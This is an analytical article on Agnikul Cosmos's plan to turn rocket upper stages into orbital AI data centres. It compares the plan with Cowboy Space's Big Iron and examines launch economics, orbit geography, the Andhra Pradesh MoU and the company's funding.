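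Bhatt unveiled the rocket, Big Iron, on 26 October. It is to be 86 m tall, with nine engines on a reusable first stage and one on the upper stage. *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* reports that the upper stage would become a 15,000 kg satellite, 132 m long once its solar panels unfold. The panels would power five racks of Nvidia GPUs.

Cowboy Space plans to reuse more of the rocket than Agnikul has described. According to Spider's Web's *Drugi stopień rakiety zostanie serwerownią AI. 86-metrowy gigant* (2026), the second stage's skin and the fairing (the nose cone that protects the payload during launch) would serve as radiators. Ammonia would help carry heat away, and the nitrogen that pressurises the tanks during ascent would later unfold the solar panels.

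Agnikul announced its plan three months before Cowboy Space did, introducing NeevCloud as a customer on 12 February 2026. It had filed its US patent in 2021, before Cowboy Space existed. Bhatt called the idea "a fundamentally novel approach to rocketry in the modern era", but Agena and POEM came earlier, so neither that description nor Agnikul's own claim to be first is accurate.

Agnikul can reasonably claim that it offered customers an upper stage as a data centre before Cowboy Space did. It can't claim the first AI data centre in orbit, and nobody has yet flown a converted upper stage as a data centre. Agnikul hopes to demonstrate its stage in the first half of 2027, and Cowboy Space aims to launch Big Iron in December 2028. Those dates put Agnikul about a year and a half ahead, although its first stage will be a test platform and Big Iron would be a complete data centre.

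Cowboy Space may still run GPUs in orbit before Agnikul does. It launched an experimental satellite, Reason-1, on 1 October, and plans to send up GPUs on a second one in 2027. It also raised $275 million in May, about five times what Agnikul proposes to invest in Tirupati.

Mediasat's *Cowboy Space Is Building Big Iron* (2026) points out that the rocket is still only a design. Cowboy Space has tested a combustion chamber, but its planned constellation of 20,000 satellites still needs approval from the US Federal Communications Commission, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cowboy Space unveils Big Iron orbital AI data center rocket* (2026). The constellation would also need 20,000 launches, so it faces the same difficulty as NeevCloud's 600 on a far larger scale. Cowboy Space will also sell outside customers space on the stage, with up to 1 MW of power. If it succeeds, it will offer Agnikul's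 product with about 100 times the capacity.

### What it costs to launch a kilowatt

At 400 to 450 kg for 10 kW, NeevCloud's satellite and its hosting platform come to 40 to 45 kg per kilowatt, which is believable. According to Universe Today's *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates 34 to 59 tonnes for a 1 MW data centre in orbit, or 34 to 59 kg per kW. Starcloud-1 comes to about 60 kg per kW, while Big Iron is supposed to need only 15.

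Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have a simple way to judge what such a mass costs. A satellite's launch pays for its access to sunlight, so they spread the price of the launch over the satellite's life and compare it with a ground data centre's electricity bill:

annual launch cost per kW = (price per kg × mass) / (power × lifetime)

Google's researchers estimate that power for a data centre on the ground costs $570 to $3,000 per kW a year. One of SpaceX's newer Starlink internet satellites weighs 575 kg, generates an estimated 28 kW and lasts five years. At $200 per kg, launching it would cost about $810 per kW for each year of its life, which is within that range. Google therefore treats $200 per kg as the launch price at which orbital computing starts to compete. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite.

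*Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a sceptical study of the economics, includes that cost. It uses benchmarks of $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000 per kW for computing infrastructure on the ground. To match these, an orbital system weighing 40 kg per kW can cost at most $250, $500 or $1,000 per kg for the launch and spacecraft combined. Each extra $1,000 per kW for operations or links to the ground lowers the limit by $25 per kg.

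Launch prices on small rockets are far above these limits. Agnikul charges by the kilogram but has no public price for Agnibaan. The best guide is Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, which also burned kerosene and liquid oxygen in two stages. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put Falcon 1's price at $30,000 per kg or more in today's money, against $3,600 for the reusable Falcon 9.

| Price per kg | Basis | Launching one 10 kW unit | Launch cost per kW | Per kW a year, over five years |
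|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Google's threshold | $80,000–90,000 | $8,000–9,000 | $1,600–1,800 |
| $500 | Sceptical study's middle limit, which also has to cover the spacecraft | $200,000–225,000 | $20,000–22,500 | $4,000–4,500 |
| $3,600 | Falcon 9 | $1.4–1.6 million | $144,000–162,000 | $28,800–32,400 |
| $30,000 | Falcon 1 | $12–13.5 million | $1.2–1.35 million | $240,000–270,000 |

At Falcon 1's price, the launch alone would cost 30 to 135 times as much per kilowatt as the infrastructure on the ground. Agnikul may well be cheaper, since it builds in India and 3D-prints its engines, but even at a third of Falcon 1's price, the launch would cost 10 to 45 times as much. A unit in an equatorial orbit that idled in the Earth's shadow would do worse, because it would deliver only 61% of the computing it could do.

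If 12 of Agnibaan's 14 tonnes are propellant, filling the rocket costs about $4,000 at the prices in Google's paper, or $8 per kg for a full 500 kg payload. The expense is in the eight engines, the tanks and the staff, and on a small rocket it is spread over only a few hundred kilograms of cargo. At $500 per kg, a full payload would bring in $250,000. Even with a reusable booster, that would have to pay for a new upper stage on every flight, as well as the launch crew and the satellite bus.

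NeevCloud's budget for the pilot, at most $1.06 million, is another reason for doubt. If that includes launching 400 kg, Agnikul can charge at most about $2,700 per kg, even if NeevCloud spends nothing on the computers. That is less than SpaceX charges on Falcon 9. At $30,000 per kg, the whole budget would launch 35 kg, a little over half the mass of Starcloud-1. Either Agnikul is subsidising its first customer heavily or the pilot will be much smaller than the advertised satellite.

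### What sharing the upper stage saves

Agnikul aims to cut costs by sharing hardware between the rocket and the data centre. The saving depends on how much of an ordinary satellite that hardware replaces.

If an independent 10 kW satellite weighed 500 kg, its structure would weigh about 100 kg, since structure makes up about a fifth of a satellite's mass as a rule of thumb. A customer on Agnikul's stage would still need perhaps half of that structure to hold the computers, panels and radiators, so using the rocket's frame would save about 50 kg. Sharing the flight computer and radio might save another 20 kg, and omitting the ring that releases a satellite from its rocket might save about 10 kg.

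The shared stage's empty tanks and engine, perhaps 250 kg, have to come down with the computers. Small chemical thrusters would need about 15 kg of extra propellant to bring that mass down from 500 km. That leaves a net saving of about 65 kg, or 13% of the independent satellite's mass. This is a rough estimate, and anything from 30 to 100 kg seems possible.

At $30,000 per kg, cutting 65 kg saves about $2 million for a customer who has already chosen a small rocket. But the customer could launch the heavier independent satellite on a Falcon 9 for $1.8 million, while launching the lighter version at Falcon 1's prices would cost $13 million. The two launches would cost the same only if Agnikul charged about 15% more per kilogram than SpaceX.

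The customer also saves the price of the parts it doesn't have to build. In Ravichandran's example of a $1 million satellite, the supporting hardware costs $500,000. Even if Agnikul provided all of it for free, the saving would cover less than a twentieth of the $11 million difference between the launches.

The panels and radiators probably offer larger savings. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite whose panels collect sunlight, hold the chips and radiate their heat, with copper cables connecting neighbouring sections. Such a design could fly on any rocket, and Google's researchers also expect orbital computers to develop in this direction.

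Agnikul could borrow Cowboy Space's idea of using the fairing as a radiator. A 10 kW unit needs at least 24 m² of radiator surface. If Agnibaan's fairing has about 2.5 m of usable length, its two halves would provide roughly 20 m², counting both faces. But rockets normally drop the fairing early in the flight to save weight. Carrying it to orbit would reduce the payload by the fairing's full mass, so this would save weight only if the fairing replaced a heavier radiator.

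### Sceptics, and the answer from Starship

Estimates of the cost of orbital computing vary widely. Mint's *SpaceX’s $2.9 trillion value is built on AI data centers* reports that the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie puts a 1 GW orbital data centre at $170 billion, three times as much as one on the ground. Launches and satellites account for about $100 billion of this. TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reports that Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, has said computing in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on the ground. Beals, who leads Google's orbital project, doesn't expect space to become the cheaper option within five years.

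Wood Mackenzie thinks orbital data centres would become competitive if launch costs fell by 70%, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Even if the whole $100 billion were for launches, a 70% cut would save $70 billion and still leave a total of $100 billion, compared with about $57 billion on the ground. The firm must be counting some other advantage, such as not having to buy electricity for years.

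Proponents reply that Starship, SpaceX's fully reusable rocket, will make launches much cheaper than they are today. SpaceX aims to cut the cost by 90%. Johnston expects orbital data centres to compete with those on the ground by mid-2028, when Starcloud plans to use a three-ton satellite with 200 kW of power. That is 15 kg per kW, less than half of Turyshev's lowest estimate, so Johnston's forecast depends on a much lighter satellite as well as cheaper launches.

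Google's forecast is slower. SpaceX's prices per kilogram have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. Starting from Falcon Heavy's $1,800 per kg and 400 tonnes:

price per kg = $1,800 × 0.8ⁿ, where n = log₂(total tonnes launched / 400)

The price reaches $200 after almost ten doublings, when around 370,000 tonnes have been launched. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that this would take about 1,800 Starship launches, or 180 a year until 2035. If only 104,000 tonnes were launched, the price would fall to about $300.

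None of this helps Agnikul much. Starship is designed to carry 50 of Starcloud's satellites at once, totalling 10 MW. Agnikul would need 1,000 launches to put up the same capacity in 10 kW units. If Starship becomes as cheap as optimists expect, Agnikul's competitors will benefit. Otherwise, orbital computing will remain too expensive for ordinary users, especially on small rockets.

A converted Agnikul stage can't easily receive new computers, so the customer has to replace the whole unit, panels included, when its chips become outdated. Turyshev's later work suggests this is less wasteful than it seems. Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* reports that replacing only the computers would cut cargo mass by 43% but the cost of each calculation by only 10%, because the new chips are so expensive. At a small rocket's prices, though, launch is a bigger part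 of the total, so the penalty for replacing the whole unit would be larger.

Agnikul may also gain because SpaceX stopped taking bookings in September for Falcon 9 launches after 2028. Some customers with small satellites may not want to wait for Starship or fly to whichever orbit it is serving.

Cost is another reason for Agnikul to concentrate on customers who already have data in orbit. *Orbital Data Centers* is harshest about general computing for users on the ground, who can rent the same service from a data centre on Earth. Operators of imaging satellites would otherwise have to wait for contact with a ground station. Starcloud already processes data in orbit for Earth-observation and military satellites, and Johnston claims it can shorten the time to a useful result from days to potentially seconds. At $30,000 per kg, a 60 kg computer like Starcloud-1 would cost $1.8 million to launch,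 or about $1,000 a day over five years, which an army watching a border might be willing to pay.

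## November 2026: the agreement with Andhra Pradesh and how it might be paid for

When Agnikul signed its MoU on 13 November 2026, it had no upper stage in orbit and one small customer for its data centres. Agnikul has described what the facility would do, but the only other terms it has published are the district, Tirupati, and an "initial" investment of ₹510 crore. The word "initial" suggests a second phase, but Agnikul hasn't given a sum or date for one.

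During the following week, Andhrajyothy's *శ్రీహరికోట సమీపాన అంతరిక్ష నగరం* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report, placed the facility in Tirupati's "space city", an industrial zone that the state is planning near the Sriharikota spaceport. It listed the land and jobs promised to other space companies but left both blank for Agnikul. On 21 November, The New Indian Express put the number of jobs for Agnikul at 350.

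By early December there was no public word of a land allotment, a construction or opening date, incentives or a government order, the document a state department uses to put a decision into effect. Agnikul's project is at an earlier stage than an ₹880 crore expansion by the metals company Hindalco. Andhra Pradesh issued a government order for that expansion on the day Agnikul signed, Yo! Vizag reports.

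### What the facility would do

According to Agnikul's own post, the facility will build data centre platforms and support launches to equatorial and low-inclination orbits. Some reports, including Andhrajyothy's, say Agnikul will also make reusable rockets there, which would overlap with a rocket assembly plant that the company promised to Tamil Nadu in August. On the day of the signing, Ravichandran, the chief executive, described a narrower plan to Jacob, for "a separate centre" that would turn upper stages into data centre platforms.

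Neither Agnikul nor the state has published a production plan, but the work would probably go roughly as follows. Technicians would add solar panels, radiators, batteries and a radio to an upper stage, then bolt on the customer's GPU stack and connect it to power and cooling. Next they would shake the finished unit as hard as a launch would, and run it in a thermal vacuum chamber, which reproduces the airlessness and temperature swings of orbit. The chamber test is particularly important because air in an ordinary workshop carries away heat and can hide a cooling fault.

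Agnikul may not have to buy all this equipment. *Andhra Pradesh Space Policy (4.0) 2025-30* (Government of Andhra Pradesh, 2025) includes plans for shared thermal vacuum chambers and vibration rigs in the Tirupati space city. But the state would need to build them large enough for a rocket stage and early enough for Agnikul to use.

A chip maker designing the GPU stack that Ravichandran is asking for would need to know how much mass the stage can carry, how much power and cooling it provides, how hard it shakes and where the connectors go. Agnikul doesn't seem to have published such a specification. With a standard one, customers could change chips without redesigning the stage, and a chip maker with no partner in the space business could get its hardware tested in orbit.

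The problem is that Agnikul's order would be small. If it reached its near-term goal of 12 to 15 launches a year and each carried 500 chips, it would need at most 7,500 chips a year, which is very few for a company that sells millions of processors. Nvidia did redesign a platform for space, but with SpaceX as its partner. A big chip maker is more likely to sell Agnikul's customers an existing board and leave them to adapt it.

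### Why the launches are divided between two states

Agnikul does not explain in its post, which ETV Bharat printed, why Tamil Nadu is to handle the polar and sun-synchronous launches, but the likely reason is Sri Lanka's location.

The inclination of an orbit depends on the latitude of the launch site and the direction in which the rocket flies:

cos i = cos φ × sin A

Here i is the inclination, φ is the latitude and A is the compass direction, measured clockwise from north. A rocket flying due east (A = 90°) gets an inclination equal to the launch site's latitude, and it can't go directly into a lower one. Sriharikota is at 13.7° north, with open sea to the east, so it suits orbits inclined at 14° or a little more.

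A sun-synchronous orbit at these heights has an inclination of about 97 degrees, which requires a launch slightly west of due south. From Sriharikota, that path crosses Chennai and much of the Tamil Nadu coast, while a path a little further east crosses Sri Lanka. Rockets from Sriharikota therefore head south-east over the sea and turn once they are clear of the island. Turning by an angle θ at speed v costs:

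Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

A 30-degree turn at 2 km per second, for example, requires a velocity change of about 1 km per second. For an Agnibaan whose upper stage and payload together weigh 600 kg in orbit, that would reduce the payload by roughly 160 kg.

India is building a second spaceport for small rockets at Kulasekarapattinam, in the Thoothukudi district of Tamil Nadu. The site is at 8.4 degrees north, close to the country's southern tip. Rockets can fly south from it over open ocean, without the turn that southward launches from Sriharikota make to avoid Sri Lanka. But Sri Lanka is about 200 km due east of Kulasekarapattinam and blocks launches in that direction, so the site is not better than Sriharikota for low-inclination launches, even though it is nearer the equator.

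"Equatorial" is a slight exaggeration for the Andhra Pradesh side. Moving a unit from a 13.7-degree orbit to one exactly above the equator would take another 1.8 km per second of velocity change, and a stage using its main engine for this would deliver less than 60% of the mass it otherwise could. Staying near 14 degrees would also be better for Indian customers. At an altitude of 400 km, the satellite would rise at least 10 degrees above the horizon for places as far north as about 26 degrees latitude, which includes most of central India but not Delhi.

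Such an orbit is poor for solar power, however. A customer who wants nearly constant sunlight needs a dawn-dusk orbit, which under Agnikul's division of the work means launching from Tamil Nadu. Agnikul would then have to move the finished unit more than 600 km south, but this is only an inconvenience, because an upper stage 1.3 m across fits on an ordinary lorry. If most customers choose dawn-dusk orbits, though, Agnikul would do better to fit the computers in Thoothukudi, where it plans to assemble its rockets, and the launch-support half of the Tirupati facility would be little used.

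### First in Asia?

Agnikul has made several versions of the claim that its centre would be a first. On 13 November it said the centre would be the first of its kind in Asia. A few days later Business Standard quoted Ravichandran calling it "one of the first such dedicated manufacturing units in Asia or Europe". This claim is weaker because it allows for others in Asia and leaves out the United States, where Cowboy Space is working on the same idea.

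Deccan Chronicle's *Technology* reported in December 2025 that Taramandal, a start-up in Visakhapatnam, was planning a 60 kg satellite data centre and had designed the satellite bus for it. Taramandal called its project India's first. Agnikul was therefore not "the first in India to think about this", despite what Moin, its chief operating officer, told Jacob in February.

China was further ahead than either. In May 2025 the company ADA Space put 12 satellites built for AI computing into orbit, the first of a planned 2,800, so manufacturers in Asia were making orbital computers well before Agnikul signed. If Agnikul builds its plant, it could still be the first in Asia dedicated to converting upper stages.

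### The state's space city

Andhra Pradesh adopted its current space policy in July 2025. The state wants to attract ₹25,000 crore of investment in the sector over ten years and create 5,000 direct jobs and 30,000 indirect ones. The ₹25,000 crore is a target for total investment from all sources, though news reports often describe "a ₹25,000 crore space city", which sounds like a construction budget. ETV Bharat's *Andhra Pradesh To Develop ‘Space City of India’ Near Tirupati* (2026) shortens the period to five years, perhaps because the policy runs for five.

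The state is planning a site for research, design and prototypes in Sri Sathya Sai district, near Bengaluru. A second site, at Routhusuramala in Tirupati district, is for manufacturing, assembly and launch support, which matches what Agnikul wants to do. In January the state planned to develop 15,000 acres there, starting with 2,801. The first phase includes a 572-acre zone for start-ups, with an incubation centre and ready-built facilities, at a cost of ₹141 crore. The New Indian Express now puts the land earmarked near Tirupati at about 5,000 acres.

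An unnamed government source told Business Standard that the result is a "compact" map within reach of Sriharikota. That description fits Routhusuramala, which is about 50 km from the spaceport, but Bellatrix Aerospace's site at Lepakshi is around 280 km away.

Four space companies signed agreements at the November summit, and Skyroot, the company that reached orbit in July, already had land:

| Company | Investment | Planned work | Land | Direct jobs |
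|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrobase | ₹800 crore | Testing rocket engines and stages | 339 acres, added to about 22 | 500 by December 2030 |
| Bellatrix | ₹550 crore | Satellites and propulsion research | 120 acres | 565 by December 2030 |
| Agnikul | ₹510 crore | Orbital data centre units, launch support and possibly rockets | Not published | 350, no date |
| Hathor Rockets | ₹250 crore | Making and testing liquid-fuelled engines | 100 acres | 200 by December 2031 |
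| Skyroot (earlier agreement) | ₹400 crore | Making and assembling rockets | 295 acres | Not published |

Business Standard and Andhrajyothy both value the summit's space deals at ₹1,800 crore, but the four projects add up to ₹2,110 crore. Without Hathor, the total is ₹1,860 crore, which a reporter or official might have rounded down, although both outlets list Hathor as a signatory. The higher figure is safer because it comes from the individual projects. With Skyroot's ₹400 crore, the companies have promised about a tenth of the state's target.

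The policy commits the state to much less money than its headline figure. Business Standard mentions a ₹100 crore SpaceTech Fund, which would cover less than a fifth of the cost of the Tirupati facility even if Agnikul received all of it. The policy also offers young companies state investment in return for shares, but an advanced-technology start-up can get at most ₹1 crore.

Land is the more valuable thing the state can offer. It is limited, so a technical committee under the Commissioner of Industries vets applications for plots in the space cities. Skyroot received land through this process. The news site Webdunia Telugu reports that Skyroot had just put a payload into orbit, and describes the allotment as a boost for the company and part of a plan to build the space city around it. Agnikul has no orbital flight to show the committee yet.

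Agnikul is connected to the state's space policy through S. Somanath, the former chairman of ISRO. The July 2025 order lists him as Andhra Pradesh's honorary adviser on space technology, and the state consulted its adviser while drafting the policy. A year later he joined Agnikul's board as an observer. It isn't clear whether he was still advising the state when Agnikul signed, and there is no sign that he influenced the agreement. But if he holds both positions when the committee considers Agnikul's land, he should stay out of that decision.

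### States bidding for the same companies

Karnataka, Tamil Nadu, Telangana and Gujarat are also planning space cities or manufacturing parks. Gujarat is aiming for $5 billion and 25,000 jobs, according to *States Weekly* (2025), a bulletin from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Andhra Pradesh's target of ₹25,000 crore is smaller, at about $2.7 billion.

The states sometimes compete openly. Early in 2026, a founder of Pixxel, which makes imaging satellites, was struggling to find land in Karnataka, and Nara Lokesh, Andhra Pradesh's IT minister, publicly invited him to come there instead. Andhrajyothy reports that Pixxel agreed to set up a unit. Lokesh told Business Standard that incentives alone don't build an ecosystem and that his state's advantage is speed.

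Companies respond by making promises to more than one state. Astrobase announced a ₹500 crore factory in Karnataka shortly before it pledged ₹800 crore to Andhra Pradesh, according to IANS's *Astrobase to invest Rs 800 crore in Andhra Pradesh* (2026). Skyroot and Agnikul each have plans in both Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu.

Agnikul signed an MoU with Tamil Nadu in August, three months before its agreement with Andhra Pradesh. Business Standard's *Tamil Nadu Investment Conclave* (2026) reports that the company would invest ₹400 crore in Thoothukudi, create 1,500 jobs and assemble reusable rockets there. The project is probably part of the 350-acre campus that Agnikul was already planning on land from the Tamil Nadu government, since Moin described that campus in 2025 as near India's upcoming launchpad.

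Agnikul promised nearly four jobs for each crore it invests in Thoothukudi, but only 0.7 in Tirupati. Fitting computers to rocket stages may need more expensive equipment and fewer people than assembling rockets, but a fivefold difference is large for two plants doing related work. The Tirupati figure seems more realistic. At 12 to 15 launches a year, 1,500 people at Thoothukudi would mean at least 100 employees for each rocket launched in a year, in a plant that only assembles and integrates them.

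Tamil Nadu is also a shareholder in Agnikul. Its industrial development corporation, TIDCO, invested ₹25 crore earlier in 2026, which would buy roughly half a percent of the company at its last known valuation. The state therefore benefits slightly if Agnikul succeeds, wherever the company builds, but it has a stronger political interest in keeping the jobs.

### From an MoU to a factory

There seems to be no public figure for how many of Andhra Pradesh's past summit MoUs have led to working factories. The government has promised an annual report that could include this figure, and the report would be especially useful if it also covered money spent and people employed.

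Andhrajyothy reports that politicians have proposed a space park near Sriharikota since M. Venkaiah Naidu, later India's vice-president, was a minister in the central government. None of the earlier proposals went ahead, including one to put the park in Sri City, an existing industrial area. The present government has gone further by adopting a policy, choosing a site and allotting land.

The number of MoUs keeps rising. Officials expected companies to sign more than 65 at a regional meeting in Tirupati district in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Over 65 MoUs Likely At CII Regional Summit In Tirupati* (2026). The two-day summit in Visakhapatnam followed less than three weeks later. Because companies sign so many, a signature alone is weak evidence that a company will build.

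SpaceFields, a Bengaluru company that makes solid rocket fuel, shows what stronger evidence looks like. Indian Defense News' *Andhra Pradesh Approves 120-Acre Rocket Fuel Facility In Anantapur* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The State Investment Promotion Committee and the State Investment Promotion Board evaluated the proposal.
2. The government approved 120.76 acres at a named industrial park, and support with water, high-voltage power and road access.
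3. The company set a date for commercial production, July 2028.

SpaceFields' plant should cost ₹46.84 crore, and the company had recently raised ₹42 crore when it got the land. Although that was nearly enough to pay for the plant, the company still allows about two years between approval and production. Agnikul's project is 11 times as expensive. Even if the state approved it early in 2027 and Agnikul built just as quickly, the facility would not open until early 2029.

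The wait need not delay the first orbital data centre units, because Agnikul can assemble one or two in Chennai. It doesn't need a factory until it has flown a converted stage and found customers for more. For now, the MoU mainly lets Agnikul get in line for land and incentives at little cost before it has to decide whether to build.

### What Agnikul has raised and what it has promised

*Agnikul undertakes India's first additive manufacturing hub for rockets* (Jacob, September 2025) put Agnikul's total funding at $45 million, about ₹400 crore at the exchange rate then. The business news site VCCircle reports that the company raised another ₹150 crore that November, at a valuation of nearly $500 million. Agnikul said it would spend this on producing components, recovering the first stage, and the Tamil Nadu campus, and did not mention the Andhra Pradesh facility.

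That round was smaller than Agnikul had wanted. Ghosh (2025) reports in *Space startup Agnikul raises ₹150 crore* that it came after an attempt to raise up to $50 million failed to interest enough investors. One of Ghosh's two unnamed sources insisted that these were separate fundraising efforts.

The Tech Portal's *India’s space-tech startup Agnikul Cosmos could raise up to $75Mn* (2026) reported in May that Agnikul was in talks to raise money again, this time $50–75 million at the same valuation of about $500 million. There is no sign that the round has closed.

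| | Amount | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Funds** | | |
| Investors up to September 2025 | About ₹400 crore ($45 million) | Received, much of it presumably spent |
| November 2025 round | ₹150 crore | Received |
| TIDCO | ₹25 crore | Received |
| Technology Development Board | Up to ₹200 crore | Committed, for the reusable rocket |
| Round under discussion in May 2026 | ₹470–710 crore ($50–75 million) | No announced closing |
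| **Plans** | | |
| Thoothukudi rocket assembly | ₹400 crore | MoU |
| Tirupati orbital data centre facility | ₹510 crore | MoU |
| Agnikul's share of the reusable rocket | At least ₹200 crore | Implied by the fund's usual rules |

Agnikul has certainly received about ₹575 crore ($65 million) from investors. The Tech Portal, using figures from companies that track start-ups, gives a total of more than $75 million, which may include rounds that Agnikul doesn't count. The two factories would together cost ₹910 crore (about $97 million), which is more than investors put into the company in its first nine years on either figure.

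The total cost could reach ₹1,110 crore, including Agnikul's share of the reusable rocket, though the projects may overlap. For example, the Thoothukudi plant would assemble reusable rockets, so Agnikul might be able to count some of the plant's cost towards both projects.

Agnikul cannot pay from its earnings either. The Tech Portal reports revenue of around ₹9 crore and a loss of about ₹43 crore for the financial year that ended in March 2024. The Tirupati investment alone is 57 times that revenue. The accounts are old, but Agnikul has not launched anything for a paying customer since then, and three years of engine tests and new facilities have probably increased its losses.

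The government's ₹200 crore can't fill the gap, because it pays for developing the reusable rocket. A second application, for the data centre, would have to wait. Business Standard's *TDB pauses accepting applications under RDI fund amid capital constraints* (2026) reports that the Technology Development Board stopped taking new proposals on 30 September, five days after signing with Agnikul. The board had received an extra ₹1,000 crore, taking its allocation to ₹3,000 crore, but had estimated that it needed ₹5,000 crore. Agnikul was fortunate to apply early, as its award was in the first group, for which the board had funds.

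### Who could pay for Tirupati

Agnikul is most likely to get the money from investors. If they still valued it at $500 million, it could raise the full ₹910 crore for both factories by selling them new shares that would make up about 16% of the company, which isn't unusual for a start-up. The harder part is finding enough investors at that price. The round Agnikul discussed in May would not quite cover the Tirupati factory at the bottom of its range. At the top, it would cover a little over three-quarters of the combined cost of the two factories and leave nothing for the rocket or the company's running costs.

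Astrobase's funding shows that money is available for Indian rocket companies. VCCircle's *Peak XV leads spacetech startup Astrobase's $75 mn funding round* (2026) reported on 30 November, 18 days after Astrobase signed its own MoU in Visakhapatnam, that the company had secured about ₹694 crore. That is 53% of the ₹1,300 crore it has promised to Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka. Agnikul's ₹175 crore from its last round and TIDCO is 19% of what it has promised to its two states. Agnikul would find the rest much easier to raise if Mission-02 succeeds, and could find it very difficult if the mission fails.

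State incentives could reduce Agnikul's final cost, but the state would probably pay them after the company had spent the money. The space policy classes projects above ₹500 crore as "mega" enterprises and allows them four years to invest instead of three. At ₹510 crore, Agnikul's project is just above that threshold. The state bases subsidies for large and mega projects only on spending on plant, machinery and equipment. If these made up 60% of Agnikul's spending, ₹306 crore would be eligible, and each 10 percentage points of subsidy would be worth about ₹31 crore.

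The news site ThePrint lists other benefits, including a rebate on land and a refund of the state's share of goods and services tax for five years. A company's total claims cannot exceed its fixed investment, but Agnikul is unlikely to get near that limit. The usual tax rate is 18%, half of which goes to the state, so even ₹1,000 crore of taxable sales within Andhra Pradesh would produce a refund of at most ₹90 crore. Sales to NeevCloud, which is based in Karnataka, would normally fall under a different tax.

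The incentives may also arrive too late to pay for construction. A tax refund requires sales, and under the policy smaller companies receive their investment subsidy in annual instalments that start only when production begins. If the state treats Agnikul the same way, investors or lenders will have to finance the construction. Over four years, the Tirupati facility would need an average of ₹128 crore a year. With Thoothukudi on the same timetable, the total would be ₹228 crore a year, one and a half times what Agnikul raised in its November 2025 funding round.

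Customers are the weakest source of funding for now. NeevCloud's pilot budget is at most 2% of what the facility should cost. Other customers could pay deposits, but few would pay much in advance for a platform that has never flown.

The rental plan would also increase the money Agnikul needs, because customers would pay for each unit's $500,000 of supporting hardware over 60 months. At 15 units a year, customers would owe Agnikul nearly $19 million (about ₹177 crore) after five years for hardware already in orbit. Agnikul would have to finance that on top of the factory, and could lose some of it if stages failed early.

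If Agnikul made a 20% profit on that hardware, or $100,000 per unit, it would have to sell about 540 units to recover the ₹510 crore spent on the factory, before any interest. That would take 36 years at 15 launches a year. A profit of $500,000 per unit, including the launch, would reduce the number to 108 and the time to about seven years. An investor would therefore have to believe that Agnikul could either sell close to the 600 units in NeevCloud's constellation or charge much more than a cheap computing service could afford.

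Agnikul could reduce the risk by first building only a hall for assembling a few units a year and using the state's shared test equipment. This would cost far less than ₹510 crore, and Agnikul could delay the remaining investment until customers had placed orders. The MoU's published terms do not prevent this, although creating 350 jobs would then take much longer.
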